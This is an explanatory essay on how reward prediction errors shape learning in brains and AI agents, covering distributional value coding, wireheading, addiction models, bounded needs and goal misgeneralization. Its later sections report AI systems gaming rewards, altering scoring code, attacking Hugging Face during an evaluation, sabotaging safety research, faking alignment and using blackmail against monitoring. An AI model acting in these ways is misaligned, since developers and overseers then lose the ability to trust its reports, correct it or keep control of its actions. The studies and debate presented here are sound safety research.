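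Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, suggests a possible source of the unequal responses. In many brain areas, cells divide their response by a term that grows with the input. As an invented example, suppose a cell responds to a reward r with r/(r + 4). Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 then produce responses of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6. If the mouse expects 4, a shortfall of 2 changes the response by 0.17 and an equal gain changes it by only 0.10, which makes the cell pessimistic. Louie presents this as a mechanism that could support distributional learning. But it also means that asymmetry can arise from ordinary limits on how cells respond, even if evolution did not select it for learning distributions.

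To better separate these explanations, researchers could test whether the cells that dopamine trains come to represent the spread of rewards, and whether they stop doing so without dopamine. More recordings of the same kind would not do much to separate them.

### Risk in the striatum

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues ran such a test in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024), published in *Nature* the following year. They trained mice with six odours. Two meant no water, two meant exactly 4 microlitres, and two meant 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance, as in the table above. The mice licked equally for the fixed and the variable water, and their faces, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two. Any difference in brain activity was therefore unlikely to reflect a preference or a movement.

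In the preprint, the researchers recorded 13,997 cells in the striatum of 12 mice. As a group, the cells responded more similarly to two odours with the same spread of rewards than to two with different spreads. A program trained to tell an odour with a fixed reward from one with a variable reward could also separate the other such pair better than chance, so the cells represented something about risk beyond particular smells. The signal was subtle and appeared only in the pattern across many cells. Fewer individual cells tracked reward variance than would be expected from odour preferences alone.

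To test dopamine's role, Lowet and colleagues injected a toxin into one side of the brain in five mice before training, killing dopamine cells that send fibres to part of the striatum. The average reward was as easy to read from the damaged side as from the healthy one, but the difference between fixed and variable water rewards was much less clear. This supports the idea that the striatum uses dopamine to learn the spread of rewards. It may also be a problem for the standard theory, which holds that the striatum uses dopamine to learn the average, because the average survived the damage. Lowet and colleagues suggest that surviving dopamine cells or the other side of the brain may have supplied the average, but they do not rule out that learning it needs no dopamine.

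They also propose that two types of cell in the striatum learn about different outcomes. D1 cells strengthen their connections mainly when dopamine rises and D2 cells mainly when it falls, so D1 cells should learn the better-than-average outcomes and D2 cells the worse ones. Imaging of each type was consistent with this. When the researchers switched the cells on or off with light, the model predicted the changes in the mice's licking better than most rival codes did. A version based on quantiles did about as well as the one based on expectiles, so the data do not identify the exact learning rule.

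*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar spread of predictions in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. Cells there also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, which is evidence about learning itself rather than about responses after training. This finding and the lesion results in mice make distributional learning in the brain more likely than it seemed in 2020. But the mice in Lowet and colleagues' main task showed no sign of acting on what their cells represented.

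### Several discount rates at once

A single value also hides how far away a reward is. With a discount factor of 0.9, all three of these rewards have the same value, but a second value with a factor of 0.5 separates them:

| Reward | Steps away | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.5 | First value ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| 1.23 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 10.5 |

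For a single reward, the ratio of the values is 1.8 (0.9/0.5) raised to the power of the delay. A ratio of 3.24 is 1.8², so the reward is two steps away. Dividing 0.81 by 0.9² then gives the reward's size, 1.

Two discount rates are not enough to determine when rewards will arrive if there may be several. A reward of 0.19 now and another of 0.94 in four steps would produce the same pair of values as a reward of 1 in two steps. More rates can separate more possibilities, but noise limits how many. At the steeper rate, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead has a value of only 0.001, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a noisy cell's signal. Adding rates also doesn't separate a reward's probability from its size, because a 50% chance of a reward of 1 has the same values as a certain reward of 0.5 at the same time. An agent that has to learn both when a reward will arrive and how likely it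 is therefore needs both kinds of variety.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that dopamine cells in mice discount the future at different rates. A cell's rate in one task was related to its rate in another, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals have the longest time horizons in the lower part of the striatum and the shortest in its upper outer part. A range of time horizons could suit an animal that has to time the notes of a song and also hunt for hours.

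In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa and colleagues (2025) used less than half a second of dopamine activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how much reward might come and when. The times on the map were related to when the mice began to act in anticipation, which suggests that the animals use some of this information.

The idea of many discount rates is older than these recordings. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a learner from many small agents with different discount factors. Although each agent discounted by a constant proportion per step, the combined learner did not. If a learner simply averages factors of 0.9 and 0.5, delaying an immediate reward by one step cuts its value by 30%, while extending a ten-step delay to eleven cuts it by only about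 10%. Such a learner would choose a reward of 0.8 now over a reward of 1 in one step. It would also choose 1 in eleven steps over 0.8 in ten, but switch to the 0.8 as the time approached.

People and animals often abandon plans they made earlier, and Masset and colleagues offer the variety of discount rates in the brain as an explanation. This gives engineers a reason for caution, because an agent that copied the brain's mixture of rates and averaged them could also abandon its plans.

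### Where the gains in machines come from

The gains from learning distributions were large by the standards of 2017 and 2018. Dabney and colleagues say that the method can at least double the performance of a deep learning system. Their own test used 57 Atari games and a version of DeepMind's game-playing program that made 200 value predictions for each action instead of one. Another comparison used a simulated human body on an obstacle course. These results show that the method helped the programs of the time, but they don't show how much it would add today because agents have improved a great deal since then.

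It is not obvious why learning the spread of outcomes helped, because a typical agent of this kind still chooses the action with the highest average. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proved that in many simple settings the extra knowledge makes no difference. For example, if a learner with a table gives rewards of 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each, then receives a 1, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards what happened, to 0.45 and 0.55. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is also 0.55. The two learners always compute the same averages, so they always choose the same actions. Where the methods differed in such settings, the distributional one could do worse.

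The benefit must therefore come from something about deep networks. One explanation is that predicting a distribution forces a network to build better internal representations. A network that predicts only averages can treat the cue for exactly 4 drops and the cue for 2 or 6 drops as the same, but one that predicts the spread has to distinguish them, which may help it learn other things. Dabney and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this.

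Lowet and colleagues looked for the same benefit in mice. On the side of the brain without its normal dopamine supply, a program was less accurate at identifying which odour the mouse had smelled, especially at telling fixed odours from variable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because losing information about risk would also remove one of the program's clues to which odour was which, even if the mouse's representation of the smells themselves was unchanged.

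Another explanation is that the newer methods are easier to train. Value networks usually learn by reducing the squared difference between their prediction and a target, and the targets are noisy and shift as the agent learns. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) instead trained these networks the way image classifiers are trained. They divided the range of values into bins and trained the network to put most of its probability near the target. In the version they favoured, the target was still a single estimated average, which they spread across neighbouring bins. The spread had a fixed shape, so it contained no information about how much rewards varied.

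The classification method still improved performance, and large networks benefited in Atari games, robotics, chess and a word game. Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. With squared error, one wildly wrong target can cause a very large update to the network, whereas the classification method limits the error signal at each output.

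This is the most serious challenge to the claim that machines gain from copying how the brain encodes value. If a network can get much of the benefit from bins that represent no real uncertainty, engineers can use the training method without copying the brain. True distributions may still add something. Both explanations could be right, and how much of the benefit each accounts for may vary with the task and the network.

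For some current systems, the average reward already determines the whole distribution. When a language model solves maths problems and a checker gives 1 or 0 at the end, an average reward of 0.3 means a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0. A distributional critic might still be easier to train, but it would give no more information about future reward than an accurate ordinary critic.

The case for several discount rates rests on a different benefit, flexibility. Suppose one option brings a reward of 1 in one step and another brings 2 in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the options are worth 0.9 and 1.18, so the agent waits for the larger reward. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 0.5 and 0.06, so it takes the smaller one. An agent that has learned both sets of values can switch between them as soon as it runs short of time, while an agent with a single rate has to learn its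 values again.

Sousa and colleagues found such a benefit in a simulated animal searching for food, where both the rewards and the animal's needs changed. Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology reports that Masset and colleagues' artificial agents also solved complex learning tasks more efficiently with several discount rates than with one. These results make the idea worth trying in larger systems, but they come from the same papers that propose it as a theory of the brain. A simulated forager also faces a much simpler world than an agent that writes software or runs a laboratory. To show that the benefit generalises, researchers would need to train agents that differ only in their value signals, including a control trained on blurred averages, and then change the rewards, deadlines or surroundings.

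### Avoiding rare disasters

A learned distribution is more clearly useful when designers want an agent to be cautious. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route that always earns 5 or a fast route that usually earns 10. On 1% of trips, the fast route instead ends in a crash, worth −400. The fast route still averages 5.9, so an agent that compares averages will take it.

A cautious agent could instead compare the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. For the fast route, the worst 5% consists of the crashes and some ordinary trips:

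(0.01 × −400 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −72

The slow route still scores 5, so the agent takes it. With 200 units that learn evenly spaced quantiles, the agent only has to average the ten lowest. Two of these will have settled at −400 and eight at 10, so their average is again −72. The designer can make the agent more or less cautious by changing how many units it averages, without retraining its predictions.

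The method requires enough units and enough experience. With only 20 evenly spaced quantiles, even the lowest would settle at 10, and the agent would miss the danger. An agent that has made 100 trips also has a 37% chance of never having crashed, in which case its distribution would show a safe road. A learned distribution describes the range of outcomes the agent has experienced, so designers need some other method to make the agent careful about outcomes it has not experienced.

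Too much pessimism is also harmful, because an agent that always looks at the worst outcomes will turn down gambles worth taking. Lowet and colleagues speculate that something similar contributes to depression, in which patients learn more from losses than from gains. They also speculate that addiction may involve giving too much weight to the best outcomes.

Richer value signals don't help when the reward itself is wrong. Every unit, optimistic or pessimistic, predicts the same reward function, so learning the full distribution of the wrong reward brings an agent no closer to what people want than learning its average. Caution can even make things worse, as with the fitness agent that attaches a step counter to a paint shaker. If honest coaching leads the user to walk either 6,000 or 14,000 steps a day with equal chance, and the paint shaker records 10,000 every day, an agent that compares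 averages has no preference, but a cautious agent prefers the paint shaker because its count doesn't vary.

Caution would discourage cheating only if the agent had sometimes lost reward for it, since only then would cheating appear among its worst outcomes.

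## Whether agents that learn from reward come to pursue reward without limit

An agent that cheats by tying its step counter to a paint shaker still has to arrange something in the world to get reward. A learner could in principle go further, taking control of the reward signal itself and no longer pursuing anything else. AI safety researchers call this wireheading. The name recalls experiments in which rats worked for electric current delivered through wires in their brains, behaviour that people often compare with drug addiction. Engineers have reason to worry about building agents on prediction-error learning if it tends to produce such behaviour. If brains mostly avoid wireheading, engineers would want to know how.

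### Rats that worked for electric current

In the early 1950s, James Olds placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and pressed a button to give it a quarter-second pulse of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports a follow-up experiment in which rats could press a lever for pulses. The rats pressed about as readily as they would for natural rewards, so the two researchers took the current to be rewarding in itself, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

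Rats pressed a pedal 200 times an hour or more when it delivered current. When it delivered none, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mainly because it lay beneath the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest.

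These rats show that a learner with direct access to its own teaching signal may use it very heavily. They are much weaker evidence about whether a learner would seek out that access. Olds gave the first rat its first pulses by hand, and it learned to seek a patch of floor. Later rats learned to seek a lever. We can explain this behavior without supposing that the rats had any idea of a reward signal, or wanted one before they had felt the current.

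### An error that learning cannot cancel

In the earlier worked example, the value of the tone stopped rising once it matched the juice, because the error had fallen to zero. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked in 2004 what would happen if a drug produced an error that could never fall to zero. Cocaine raises dopamine by acting directly on the brain's chemistry, so it might do so however well the animal predicted the dose. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

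δ = max{γ·[r + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

where D is the extra dopamine from the drug, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. The first is the ordinary TD error plus D. The second is D alone, so the error can never be smaller than D.

Redish gave his simulated drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. Suppose there is no discounting, nothing follows the drug and the learning rate is 0.5. The value of taking the drug climbs to about 1 in the usual way. After that, every dose adds 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125, so the value reaches 2 after 80 more doses and never levels off.

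The max in Redish's model makes the value grow without limit. If the drug only added 0.025 to each error, the value would settle at 1.025, where the error is 1 − 1.025 + 0.025 = 0, and the learner would overrate the drug very slightly. The model's unlimited growth therefore depends on the assumption that a drug can never turn out worse than predicted.

The model explains several features of addiction. Its simulated user still responds to alternatives, as cocaine users do when experimenters offer them money instead, but a given alternative has less effect as the number of doses grows. Raising the cost of the drug reduced its simulated use only about half as steeply as raising the cost of natural rewards reduced theirs. The model also differs from an economic theory in which addicts maximise their long-run satisfaction as they see it, because Redish's user ends up turning down larger rewards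 for a smaller one. The user's forecast of reward no longer matches the reward it gets, so it isn't pursuing reward without limit.

### How the runaway model fared

Redish predicted from the formula that, after training, both the cue and the cocaine would raise dopamine, whereas a predicted natural reward no longer does. Researchers had already measured both responses in rats. He also predicted that drugs would not show blocking, which occurs only if a predicted outcome produces no error. In his model, a drug always produces an error of at least D.

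Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, accept that this result refutes the prediction. They also object that in Redish's model a user's decisions about ordinary rewards stay healthy, although people and animals with long experience of cocaine respond less to ordinary rewards.

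Their own model measures every reward against a baseline, which drug use slowly raises. The rising baseline increasingly cancels D, until the drug no longer always produces a positive prediction error. The drug's value then stops climbing and even declines a little, and blocking occurs again. The raised baseline also makes ordinary rewards seem worse. It falls only gradually, as the user experiences rewards other than the drug.

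Redish had called an unlimited value "highly unlikely", because the body adapts to drugs. In one version of his simulation, dopamine was 1% less effective with each dose than with the one before. In the example above, the guaranteed errors from all future doses could then add no more than 1.25 (0.0125 × 100) to the drug's value.

Two decades later, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. If the prediction errors caused by a drug accumulate, dopamine cells should respond far more to cues for the drug than to other cues. The researchers recorded cells in rats that had learned to associate one tone with sugar and another with remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. The 21 dopamine cells they compared responded about equally to the two tones, although the rats would work harder for the drug.

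In a second experiment, one sound meant water and another meant the same water plus the drug. Rats that had taken the drug before were quicker to go to the right feeder after the drug sound. Their dopamine cells responded more strongly than those of drug-free rats to nearly everything, including the arrival of plain water, but not much more so to the drug cues. One rat that had taken plenty of the drug was not especially eager for it, and its cells looked like those of drug-free rats. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids strengthen the response to all cues that predict reward in the place where the animal takes the drug. They also cite evidence that rats press less when a dose is smaller than they expected, which suggests that a drug can be less rewarding than expected.

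This is strong evidence against the runaway account for opioids. It is less decisive for cocaine, which Redish had in mind, and the firing of dopamine cells is only a rough guide to how much dopamine they release. But cocaine's value doesn't seem unlimited either. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a test in which each reward took more presses to earn than the last, and experimenters recorded the most presses a rat would make for one reward. Cocaine builds up in the body and makes rats more active, so they may press more without wanting it more. When the experimenters imposed a 10-minute wait after every reward, the maximum for cocaine fell to about the same level as the maximum for sweetened water, which the wait hadn't changed.

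A learner can go badly wrong even if all its values stay finite. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* models decisions at several levels, from abstract plans down to movements, with each level training the one below. The drug adds a fixed amount to its own value at each step down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that punishment has lowered the value of drug-taking to −0.5 at the top level and each step adds 0.3. Its value at the next three levels is then −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4. The upper two levels favor stopping, but the habits at the lower two still favor taking the drug, so it would be hard to say that the person "wants" it without specifying the level.

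### Rewards that depend on need

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal but not to a full one. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this into a theory of reinforcement learning that they called homeostatic, after the processes that keep body temperature and blood sugar steady. In their theory, each need has a set point. The distance from the set point determines a drive, and reward is the amount by which an event reduces the drive.

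Take a need with a set point of 100 and let the drive be the square of the deviation. At a level of 80, the drive is 20² = 400. Meals then bring these rewards:

| Level before | Size of meal | Level after | Change in drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 95 | 400 to 25 | +375 |
| 95 | 15 | 110 | 25 to 100 | −75 |
| 95 | 5 | 100 | 25 to 0 | +25 |

The second large meal gives the animal a reward of −75, although it is the same food. No series of meals starting from 80 can give a total reward of more than 400.

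An animal might still try to earn more by starving itself so as to enjoy the next meal. The theory rules this out, because reward is a change in drive, so getting hungry costs as much as eating earns. An animal at 100 that lets itself fall to 80 loses 400. If it eats its way back one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9, it gains only 360. More generally, if an agent discounts by γ per step, its total reward works out as

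drive(now) − (1 − γ) × [drive(next) + γ·drive(two steps on) + …]

so collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set point are the same task. A designer who copied only half of this, with a reward for eating when hungry and no penalty for becoming hungry, would build an agent that profits from going round in circles, like the boat in the racing game.

On this account, a reward learner can have enough without any change to its learning rule, because the limit comes from the reward function. But the limit works only as well as the animal can measure its needs. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates from taste how much a mouthful will help. A sweetener with no calories can fool that estimate. Similarly, a machine that reads its needs from a gauge might learn to tamper with the gauge.

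### The salt experiment

A stored value can also become outdated when reward changes with need. Suppose a TD learner has given a cue a value of −1 because it leads to something unpleasant. If that outcome would now be worth +1, the learner can discover this only by trying it. With a learning rate of 0.5, one trial would raise the cue's value to 0 and a second would raise it to +0.5.

Robinson and Berridge showed in 2013 that rats can adjust what they pursue when their bodies' needs change. They repeatedly presented a lever and then squirted an intensely salty liquid into the rats' mouths, until the rats shrank away from the lever whenever it appeared. Then they gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in that state.

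They could not have learned this from prediction errors, because nothing good had yet followed the lever. Their brains must have recorded that the lever predicted salt, then re-evaluated salt based on what the body now lacked. Byrnes's thought assessors could work this way, with one predicting the taste of salt and the hypothalamus determining whether salt is currently good. An engineer could get part of the effect by feeding the level of each need into the value function, but there would be no particular reason to expect a network trained only on periods without a salt shortage to respond correctly to its first one.

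The experiment is usually presented as a success for the brain, but it also shows a risk in building machines with needs. The rats' behaviour towards the lever reversed at once, with no further training, when their internal state changed. Developers who had tested a machine with needs only while those needs were met would know little about what it would do when they were unmet.

### Bounded needs as a safety measure

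Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have turned these ideas into tests for AI. Their 2024 benchmarks place agents in small grid worlds where they must eat and drink enough but not too much, balance several needs, or share resources with others. The tests are meant to catch agents that try to maximise something they need only in limited amounts, a mistake that ordinary scores would reward.

*BioBlue* (2025) tested language models on text problems in which, for example, they had to keep a quantity near a target over many turns. The models often managed this for a while, and sometimes to the end. In other runs they began to push the quantity ever higher, or focused on one objective and neglected the rest, and after that they rarely recovered. They had clearly understood the target, since they had been meeting it, but nobody had trained them on bounded rewards for these tasks. The result therefore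 shows that a language model can drift away from a limit in its instructions, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave if its reward function had included the limit from the start.

Another doubt is that a satiable agent, once satisfied, may still gather resources to make sure it stays satisfied. Suppose the agent above is at its set point of 100 but has a 1% chance of a shortage that would take it to 80. Its expected drive is 0.01 × 400 = 4. A reserve that cuts the risk to 0.1% lowers this to 0.4, a gain of 3.6. A second reserve that cuts the risk tenfold again gains 0.36, and a third gains 0.036. The gains never reach zero, so the agent would keep building reserves if doing so required no effort or resources.

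The gains do shrink with each reserve, however. If the effort of building a reserve subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, the agent builds the first and stops. An agent that earns 1.5 for every unit of food, with no upper limit, would find the thousandth reserve as worthwhile as the first. Bounded needs therefore weaken the motive to gather resources enough that a modest penalty can outweigh it. This helps people only if the agent is also penalized for harming them, and a very capable agent might need little effort to build reserves.

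### Turner's argument that reward is a chisel

So far this section has discussed how to limit an agent's desire for reward. Alexander Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that agents that learn from reward would have this desire at all. He argues that reward shapes the agent, and that this is no reason to expect the agent to want reward.

He imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot then works out that it could press the button itself, it can foresee that doing so would make it press the button more often in future. But its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, which give it no reason to want that change.

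Language model training fits this picture in one respect, because a model can learn from many rewards without perceiving any of them. In the example of eight answers to a maths question, each correct answer got +1.73. The formula that changed the weights used that number, but the model never received it as input.

Proofs that some reward learners end up with the policy that earns the most reward assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, so they don't refute Turner. People don't do that with heroin, and an agent that can predict where an action would lead need not do it either. Olds's rats also fit Turner's argument, since an experimenter had to give them current before they would work for it.

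Turner's argument shows that an agent that learns from reward won't necessarily want reward, but it doesn't rule out that the agent could come to want it. If the robot knocked the button with its elbow, the next update would strengthen whatever it had just been doing. The argument is also weaker for an agent designed to predict future reward and choose the plan with the highest prediction. Such an agent would choose to press the button once it accurately predicted the reward from pressing it.

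### Fitting motives to reward too closely

Byrnes agrees with Turner that learned motives and reward can differ, and both use people who avoid addictive drugs as an example. He is more worried about what happens as training continues. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes prediction errors as shaping an agent's desires to match its reward function more and more closely. Stopping this process too early leaves the agent with rough desires that its designer may not have intended. But a very close match is also dangerous, because the agent then wants whatever the reward function rewards, including things it rewards by mistake. He treats wireheading as an extreme case of this.

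A small example shows both problems. Let a cleaning robot value two things, a tidy room and a high number on its score display, and let reward depend on the display. The prediction is the sum of the weights of whatever is present, and each of those weights changes by half the error:

| Experience | Weight of tidy room | Weight of high display |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| Room tidy, display high, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
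| Room untidy, display high, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Room tidy, display broken, reward 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Many more of the last two | 0 | 1 |

After the first experience, the robot cares about tidiness as much as about the display, which is the sort of outcome Turner has in mind. Later experiences separate the two, and the robot loses its concern for tidiness as it corrects its forecasts, without needing to want reward. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the agent experiences and whether it is still learning at the time.

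An agent with foresight might avoid experiences that would change what it wants, just as people avoid a first dose of an addictive drug. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring. People who take disulfiram to put themselves off alcohol are in effect editing their own reward function, and we approve because we share their aims. But if an agent edited its own reward function, its programmer would find it hard to predict what the agent would end up wanting.

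Designers could instead stop the sculpting themselves by setting the learning rate for desires to zero after a certain time. In the table, they would want to stop after the first experience. Byrnes thinks a single cut-off is too crude, because the agent's desires would depend on the order of its experiences, and it would then have to apply those early desires to situations unlike any it had met. He prefers to pause learning selectively, as he thinks the brain does with concern for absent people, but he says he has no neat solution.

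Readers of his post raised two further possibilities. One pointed to proposals for agents that let people shut them down. These work only if the agent maximises its reward, so designers who use them would want the close fit that Byrnes fears. Another suggested that an agent could treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, the way a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. Such an agent would allow for error in the reward, so it would hesitate before doing anything irreversible. It would also have little reason to tamper with the signal, because heating a thermometer doesn't warm the room. It is difficult, though, to specify what the reward is evidence of in terms a program can use.

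### What recent AI systems do

Current systems exploit the difference between what a reward measures and what its designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, 16 of them previously undocumented, from more than 100 researchers. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to appear to have succeeded. This is closer to wireheading than the paint shaker is, because the agent changed what it perceived and left the task undone. But it used moves the game allowed and did not alter the signal that trained it.

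Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour, so most of their cases arose in the course of other work. But they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. They also report that large models trained on internet text still show these failures, sometimes in worse forms.

Unlike Turner's robot, which had no thoughts about its button until it worked out what the button did, a language model has read about reward, graders and training before it receives its first reward. Training can therefore directly strengthen thoughts about the grader whenever they help the model earn a high score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models had raised their results on some tasks by altering the code that timed or scored their work. In August 2026 it reported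 that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An interest in the scorer is still not the same as a desire for reward. A model that tampers with a test might care about the score, or it might take passing the test to be what the user asked for. It might also be repeating a trick that worked in training, with no view about why. These motives lead to the same behaviour on the test and could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers could let a model raise a visible score while making clear that a different number would decide its reward. A model that cared about reward should ignore the visible score, and one that had simply learned to raise scores should not. (Experiments that train models to exploit rewards bear on the related question of how such habits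 spread.)

### When the agent is capable enough

For a very capable agent, it may matter less whether its goal is reward or something that resembles what its designers wanted. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, not on how they come about. The designer's real preferences are too complicated to write down, so the objective contains only limited information about them.

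Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One acts at random, knowing nothing about the world or what anyone wants, and will probably fall over and lie there. The other is extremely capable but pursues a random objective, and it will rearrange the world to suit that objective, which may produce something nobody would recognise or want. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with almost any objective of this kind unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An agent of limited ability can be safe and useful with the same objective.

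Capping the reward doesn't avoid this result. Their model already limits the designer's true rewards to between −1 and 1, and the agent's objective has a best possible outcome. A need with a set point might leave many outcomes tied for best, some of them harmless. But the model breaks ties by working down a fixed list, and the harmless outcomes need not come first. A designer would have to add a preference for leaving things alone and specify that carefully too.

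The proof applies only under certain conditions, one of which is that the objective stays fixed. Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which user complaints keep changing the reward function, doesn't meet that condition as long as the agent can't control the complaints. The proof also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do, though Marklund and colleagues point out that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do.

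## Whether the learning rule decides how an agent's values generalise

Many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training, so even a perfect reward function doesn't determine what an agent will pursue when its circumstances change. If that depends on how the agent computes its prediction errors, engineers who abandon the brain's dopamine-based method may change their agents' motives as well as their learning speed. But copying the brain's method would do little for safety if what an agent pursues depends instead on the rewards, the training situations and what the agent already knows.

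Experiments on this question often change several things at once. The dopamine theory is about the error term, but switching from reinforcement learning to imitation changes much more, including whose behaviour the agent learns from.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent couldn't memorise a route and became good at crossing levels it had never seen.

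When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking because the agent earned no reward for running past the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so getting the coin doesn't necessarily mean that an agent wanted it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

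Small changes to the training levels had a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

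### What the learner contributes

A simple critic shows why these changes matter. Suppose it predicts reward by adding a weight for "coin" to a weight for "end of level", and the coin's reward is 1. In training the two always appear together, so the prediction error reaches zero once the weights add up to 1, however they are split. If the wall at the end is easier to recognise than the coin and its weight changes four times as fast, learning stops with 0.8 on the end of the level and 0.2 on the coin. Once some levels separate the two, further training moves all the weight to the coin, as it moved the cleaning robot's to the display. In this example, the learner's own tendencies affect the final weights only when the training levels never separate the two.

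Langosco and colleagues observed such a tendency in another maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Researchers call a preference among solutions that fit the training equally well an inductive bias. Its sources may include the update rule, the network's design and the way the game draws its pictures. These experiments can't separate the update rule's effect from the others, because all the video-game agents learned by PPO, the algorithm that uses a critic.

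Even a single agent can learn two different goals from the same rewards. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An agent's value function, meaning its forecast of reward, may therefore not reveal what the agent will pursue.

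### The same hack with and without permission

In language models, the effect of a reward can also depend on what the model has already learned about cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where they could cheat the tests, for example by making the program exit before any test ran. The models learned about these hacks either from their prompts or from specially written documents.

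Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but did not become misaligned elsewhere.

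In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using GRPO, which has no critic. The models that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then scored the models' misalignment on ten measures, including whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained without permission to cheat had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

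The reward and the update formula were the same in both conditions. Jose and Stastny think that models learn during pretraining to associate reward hacking with wider misbehaviour. If so, permission to cheat may weaken the association, because cheating then counts as following instructions. But the prompt can also change what a model writes during training, for instance by leading it to discover the hacks sooner, so the two groups don't learn from the same experience.

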